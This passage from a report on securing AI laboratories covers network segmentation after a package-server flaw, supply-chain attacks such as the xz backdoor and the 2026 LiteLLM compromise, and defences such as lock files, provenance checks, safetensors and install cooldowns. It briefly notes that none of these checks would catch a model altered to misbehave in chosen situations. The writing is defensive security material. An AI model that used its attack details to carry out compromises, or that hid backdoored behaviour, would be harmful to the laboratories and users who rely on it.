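The proxy was Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which released a fix for all customers. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) explains that JFrog updated its cloud service itself, while customers who ran their own copies had to install the new version. According to Willison, the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI. JFrog says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but it doesn't date that event and has an interest in appearing quick.

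Before the fix was ready, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls and accepted that research would slow down. In August, OpenAI described longer-term changes to its research network:

- Research clusters can reach only a short list of approved outside destinations, and the restrictions also cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
- High-risk jobs have no direct or indirect internet access. They may use only a store of previously downloaded material, and only where a workflow needs it.
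- Separate gateways and firewalls enforce the limits, with further controls to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own boundaries.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can still reach.
- Several independent systems watch for attempts to get round the limits, including unusually large transfers.

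These changes rightly treat shared services as boundaries. The store of downloaded material is still a shared service, though a much simpler one if it never fetches anything live for high-risk jobs. OpenAI allows live fetching for some other research jobs case by case, so those jobs keep a riskier link. This description comes from OpenAI itself, which published it before some of the work was finished.

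### How much segmentation reduces damage

Government security agencies recommend segmenting networks. CISA expects smaller zones to limit how far an intruder can spread and to make unusual traffic easier to see. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) recommends both large and small zones to contain intrusions. This advice is the judgement of people who have seen many attacks, but CISA gives no measurements of how much damage segmentation prevents.

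Authorised attacks by professional testers, known as red-team exercises, provide more direct evidence. In November 2024, CISA described one against an American critical infrastructure organisation. The testers broke into the organisation's internet-facing zone, moved from there into the internal network, and took control of its account management system. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too much on security software on individual machines and had too little protection in the network. The exercise shows what can happen when boundaries are weak, but CISA did not repeat it on a well-segmented copy of the network.

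In 2022, the security firm Bishop Fox compared defenses by running simulated ransomware attacks for Illumio, which sells segmentation software. Illumio reported that its product stopped the attacks within ten minutes, nearly four times as fast as detection software alone. However, Illumio paid for the test, and the result may not apply to a spy who is prepared to wait for months, because ransomware tries to spread quickly.

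Two attacks illustrate the value of isolating systems from each other. In 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the payment terminals and took about 40 million card numbers. The contractor's account did not need a route to those terminals. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped nearly all of the servers that managed logins at the shipping company Maersk. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it from the network, and Maersk used it to rebuild the rest.

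These cases don't give a reliable estimate of how much segmentation helps. Investigators write about break-ins that spread, and an incident may be too small to publish if the intruder never gets beyond one zone. Organisations that segment carefully probably also patch faster and watch their networks more closely, so simply comparing their losses with those of other organisations would overstate the benefit of segmentation.

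The strongest argument for segmentation is therefore that an intruder cannot attack a service over the network without a route to it. The evidence that segmentation reduces damage in practice is fairly good, but the size of the reduction is unknown, and none of these tests or incidents involved an AI training cluster.

### Rules that decay

Critics of segmentation object that the network soon stops matching the plan. For example, an administrator may allow a temporary connection for an engineer with a deadline, and nobody removes it. Death (2026) writes in *Operating at the Speed of the Adversary* that flat networks persist because they are easier to deploy and maintain, and that many trusted links between systems are too broad because nobody has revisited them. When Anthropic announced its new protections, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the work still to do.

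The objection is serious because one forgotten exception can undo a boundary. Staff may also trust the boundary too much and leave the systems behind it poorly protected.

Making exceptions expire by default can prevent much of the decay. If staff add two a month and nobody removes any, there are 120 after five years. If each one instead expires after 90 days unless its owner gives a new reason to keep it, there are about six at any time, few enough to review every month, plus any that are renewed.

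Testing new rules before enforcing them also reduces the number of exceptions people need. CISA suggests running the rules in a permissive mode, which records forbidden connections without blocking them, so that staff discover what they forgot to allow. An AI laboratory should probably leave this mode on for a whole training run, because some connections occur only when a machine fails and the job restarts from a saved copy.

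The laboratory can then test the boundaries with a small program in each zone that tries every night to open connections the plan doesn't allow, and raises an alarm if any succeed. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to run broader tests of this kind. A nightly test would find a forgotten exception within a day if it tries that connection. It won't find an unknown flaw in a service the plan allows, so the list of permitted services has to stay short even when every rule works.

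## Controlling what enters the AI supply chain

Network rules that let training jobs download packages also let in whatever those packages contain. A laboratory takes in packages, container images, model files and datasets from thousands of people it has never dealt with, and it can't read all their code.

Such a component may contain a flaw its developers don't know about, like the forgotten permission check in the package server, or someone may have made it malicious on purpose. In the MIT lecture *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and defending against attacks as separate jobs, and defines a supply chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery".

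A malicious component, like the planted flaws Lohn describes, is useful to the attacker from the day the laboratory installs it. Installing updates quickly closes known flaws but also brings in malicious releases sooner. Delaying updates gives others time to notice a malicious release but rarely reveals an accidental flaw. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the median time from the first vulnerable version to publication of the flaw is about 71 months, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026).

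### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux distributions use widely. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

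On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands through the remote login service without logging in. Debian added the release to its unstable version two days later. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed logins using too much processor time. He found the cause on 28 March, 33 days after the release. By then, the backdoor had reached only development and test versions of Debian and Fedora.

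The signature on the xz release did not protect users because, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in a reply to Freund, the attacker clearly had the signing key. Part of the backdoor was only in the release archive, so a distribution that built xz from the public code repository would have left that part out. But release archives often contain extra files, and a maintainer could have hidden that part in the repository too.

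Lohn's model of code revision suggests how long a planted flaw might last without such luck. It assumes that developers notice an obvious flaw when they change anything in the same file, but a well-disguised one only when they change the line itself. On the curves fitted to Firefox's C++ code, developers change about 83% of files but only 24% of lines over ten versions, which took more than a year.

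### The package attacks of 2026

The attackers behind the best-known cases of 2026 stole publishing access rather than spending years earning trust. LiteLLM, an AI gateway, used the security scanner Trivy in its release process. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP had broken into Trivy with a stolen access token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a publishing token exposed through Trivy.

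The group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. Their code collected cloud keys, login keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the versions after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI blocked the versions itself and timed each step.

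People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, but one build system can download a package many times a day, so there were probably far fewer victims. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack reached over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. That page is an AI-generated summary and is weaker evidence than PyPI's records.

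A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Their malware started endless copies of itself and crashed the machines it was on, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*.

A week later, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, an attacker used the stolen account of axios's lead maintainer to publish malicious versions that stayed on npm for only a few hours. In May, TeamPCP published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's developer packages in six minutes. Resilient Cyber reports that the campaign reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours.

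| Package | Malicious release | Time to removal | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | 24 February 2024 | 33 days to discovery | Development and test versions of Linux distributions |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads |
| Telnyx, a telephony library | 27 March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | – |
| axios, a library for web requests | 31 March 2026 | Hours | – |
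| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | – | 84 versions of 42 packages |

### Bringing in a package

Before running LiteLLM in the serving zone, engineers record it in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the program needs, including packages that other packages bring in. The installer then refuses any file with a different hash. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version and fetched the latest one. According to LiteLLM's security notice, the official container image escaped the attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

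As with model weights, a matching hash proves only that the file is the one someone approved earlier, and that file may be malicious. Pinned versions also keep their known flaws until someone updates the lock file.

The laboratory's package server, acting as a private mirror, downloads each approved file once and gives every machine that copy. The laboratory can then keep working if the original disappears, but the mirror can also keep a malicious package after PyPI has withdrawn it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports over 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors. The package server should therefore check daily for releases that PyPI has withdrawn.

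The server can also scan packages before storing them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 1,596 packages in use at a large software company. The detector raised about 1.24 false alarms a day, which a security team could check in a few minutes.

If the package has a signature, the server checks it next. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed this exact file. If nobody has stolen the key, the signature also shows who made the file, but it doesn't show that the file is free of flaws, so Jia Tan's releases would have passed this check.

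Build provenance is a record of which build service made a file, from which source code and by which steps. SLSA, a widely used framework, requires this record to exist at build level 1 and to be signed by a hosted build service at level 2. At level 3, the service must also keep its signing key away from the build steps. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM seem to have bypassed the project's build process and uploaded their files directly, so a rule requiring provenance from that process would have blocked those files.

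A rule that rejects any release with weaker provenance (evidence of origin) than an earlier one works only if the project normally publishes provenance. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this rule as a setting in the installer pnpm. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the study had any provenance before the attack. The setting also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

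Provenance can't show that the source code or the build process was trustworthy. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, as ReversingLabs notes, because the attackers had got into the project's own build process.

Finally, the laboratory stores a list of the finished program's components, often called an SBOM (software bill of materials). After the LiteLLM attack, a laboratory with good lists could have searched them for the two bad versions and found every affected program within minutes. A specialist quoted by ReversingLabs says the average application contains over 1,100 open-source components, 64% of which are brought in by other components, so an inventory compiled from memory would miss most of them. Even a stored list may be incomplete, because it contains only what its author or scanning tool recorded.

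### Bringing in a container image

Engineers often request a container image by a tag such as "stable", which the publisher can later attach to a different image. A digest, the hash of the image, always identifies the same image. Version tags for source code can also be moved. In the Trivy attack, the intruders moved existing tags to malicious code, so even users who had chosen an old version number could receive the malicious code.

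LiteLLM has signed its container images since the attack. It recommends checking them against a public key from one fixed point in the project's history, because an intruder who could replace the key could also sign a malicious image.

The laboratory then builds its own image on top, using only packages from its own server, and signs it. If the cluster accepts only images with the laboratory's signature, nobody can start an image that skipped these steps unless they steal the signing key or find a flaw in the signature check. The laboratory still has to rebuild its images regularly because they contain operating system packages that need security fixes.

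### Bringing in a model file

Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so opening a model from a stranger can run that person's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has restricted what it loads from these files by default, but researchers found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions, where it was optional.

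The safetensors format avoids the problem by having no place for instructions. A file starts with a short description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), and the rest is the numbers. A program that loads the file only has to copy the numbers into memory. The loader could still have a flaw, and some models come with separate Python code, which the laboratory has to review like any other package.

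If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated machine and keep only the converted copy. The original signature does not match the converted file, so the laboratory has to record a new hash and sign that file itself.

None of these steps would reveal a model that someone had altered to misbehave in chosen situations.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
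|---|---|---|
| Fixed version and hash | The file is the one someone approved | Whether it was safe to approve |
| Private mirror | Machines received the laboratory's stored copy | Whether that copy is malicious or flawed |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed this file | Whether the signer is honest and the key is safe |
| Build provenance | A certain service built the file from certain source code | Whether the code and the build steps are honest |
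| Component list | Its author or tool recorded these components | Missing entries and unknown flaws |
| Safetensors format | The file has no place for code to run on loading | How the model behaves, and flaws in the loader |

### Installing at once or waiting

A cooldown is a rule that keeps the laboratory from installing a release until it has been public for a set number of days. Even a short cooldown stops most known attacks that rely on malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents involving 41 malicious releases and found that a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of those releases. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

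The drawback is a longer patch gap. In the BeyondTrust case, attackers were using a new flaw within four days of its disclosure. The table shows the results of applying four policies to LiteLLM, xz and a flaw like BeyondTrust's, with a fix released on the day of disclosure and the first attacks four days later.

| Policy | Malicious LiteLLM release | xz backdoor | Fix for the attacked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
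| No wait | Installed if an update runs in those 2½ hours | Installed | In time |
| 3 days | Avoided | Installed | In time, by one day |
| 14 days | Avoided | Installed | Ten days late |
| 14 days, but security fixes at once | Avoided | Installed | In time |

If the laboratory installs 100 security fixes a year, then at Google's rate of one exploited flaw in 431, about one fix every four years would repair a flaw that attackers use. If delaying one of those fixes does as much damage as installing a malicious release, waiting 14 days to install everything does more good than harm only if it keeps out more than one malicious release every four years. Nobody knows how many malicious releases the wait would keep out of a given laboratory, but the split rule keeps most of the benefit of waiting without delaying the fixes.

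An attacker can exploit the split rule by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The laboratory should let a release skip the wait only when an independent advisory names that exact version, and should still check the release's hash and provenance. GitHub's update tool Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown by default, but it proposes them only after someone has published an advisory. A fix that a maintainer releases quietly before the advisory will wait with the ordinary updates.

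For many projects, a short cooldown adds little to existing delays. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, in the Maven registry for Java, projects with no sign of using Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a security release, compared with 10.4 days for projects that had set up regular version updates. Dependabot probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the projects that set up updates may also be better run in other ways.

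Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is a poor sign of safety. Sonatype sells competing protection, but the xz backdoor supports its point. So does a case described in *CHASE* (2026), in which a package that stole cloud credentials stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. A cooldown protects against malicious releases that others discover quickly, but a patient attacker can try to outlast it.

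Even if every project waited to install new releases, researchers could still notice attacks, because they scan new packages without installing them on production systems. Reports from users did help with LiteLLM, but most projects do not wait at all. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had used Dependabot's cooldown by April 2026, and most of those chose seven days.

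The cooldown rule also has to work as intended. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project whose cooldown had no effect because someone had misspelled the name of the setting. In recent versions of pnpm, the default one-day cooldown still allows a release less than a day old if no older one meets the version requirement. Staff can test their own rule by trying to install a release published that morning.

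### Treating suppliers as already compromised

Some malicious files will pass every check. To limit the harm they can do, the laboratory should open incoming models and datasets on a machine that has no credentials or outgoing connections, and erase the machine after each job. Staff can convert and test a model there, then send only the converted file onwards. They can also use the machine to unpack dataset archives and decode images and video, since a malformed file might exploit a flaw in FFmpeg or a similar library.

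This works against both dangers. On such a machine, the LiteLLM malware would have found no keys to steal and had no way to send data to the attackers. Datadog advises treating every credential on an ordinary server as exposed if the server installed either malicious version of LiteLLM.

Hosted services need limits too. A scanner that only reads code should not be able to obtain a token for publishing packages. After the attack, LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones tied to a registered build process. An AI gateway has to hold keys for model providers, but the laboratory can give it a separate key with a spending limit for each provider. Google's analysts warn that intruders who reach a company's AI systems through a compromised package could use the company's own models to find and copy sensitive information, according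 to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

The laboratory also has to be able to manage without a supplier. LiteLLM stopped all releases after the attack and published a new version on 30 March, six days later. In that time, its users could not have received a fix for an unrelated flaw. A laboratory with a stored copy of the last good version could have kept its service running, and one that could build LiteLLM from source could have repaired an urgent flaw itself. A laboratory that uses a gateway would also benefit from testing in advance whether its applications can connect to a model provider without it.

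### Official guidance, and what small teams can afford

NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends that developers verify the integrity and origin of outside models and datasets, and scan and test models before use. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies published joint advice on AI data, which recommends recording where data came from, checking hashes and signing approved versions. Hashes and signatures can't show that the publisher's original data was sound. The joint advice is mainly a list of risks and precautions, although Resilient Cyber describes it as confirmation that adversaries are already poisoning AI systems.

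PyPI's advice after the LiteLLM attack is more specific and takes almost no effort to follow. It recommends lock files with hashes, a three-day cooldown for ordinary releases, and a vulnerability scanner so that the cooldown doesn't delay security fixes. The cooldown stops the installer from using any release newer than the set limit, including indirect dependencies. The installer uv already supported this setting, and PyPI expected pip to add it in April 2026.

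A small team can do all of that in an afternoon. It can also choose safetensors files, open unfamiliar models in a temporary container with no credentials or network access, and turn off package installation scripts. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* estimates that ignoring those scripts would have avoided most of the year's major npm attacks. Ignoring them would not have been enough in the LiteLLM compromise, where one malicious version hid its code in the gateway's server program.

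A private mirror with its own scanning needs someone to maintain it and check its alerts every day, so a team of five is probably better off using the public registry with a lock file and a cooldown on new releases. If the team can take one more step, it should move publishing keys and cloud credentials off the machines that install new packages.
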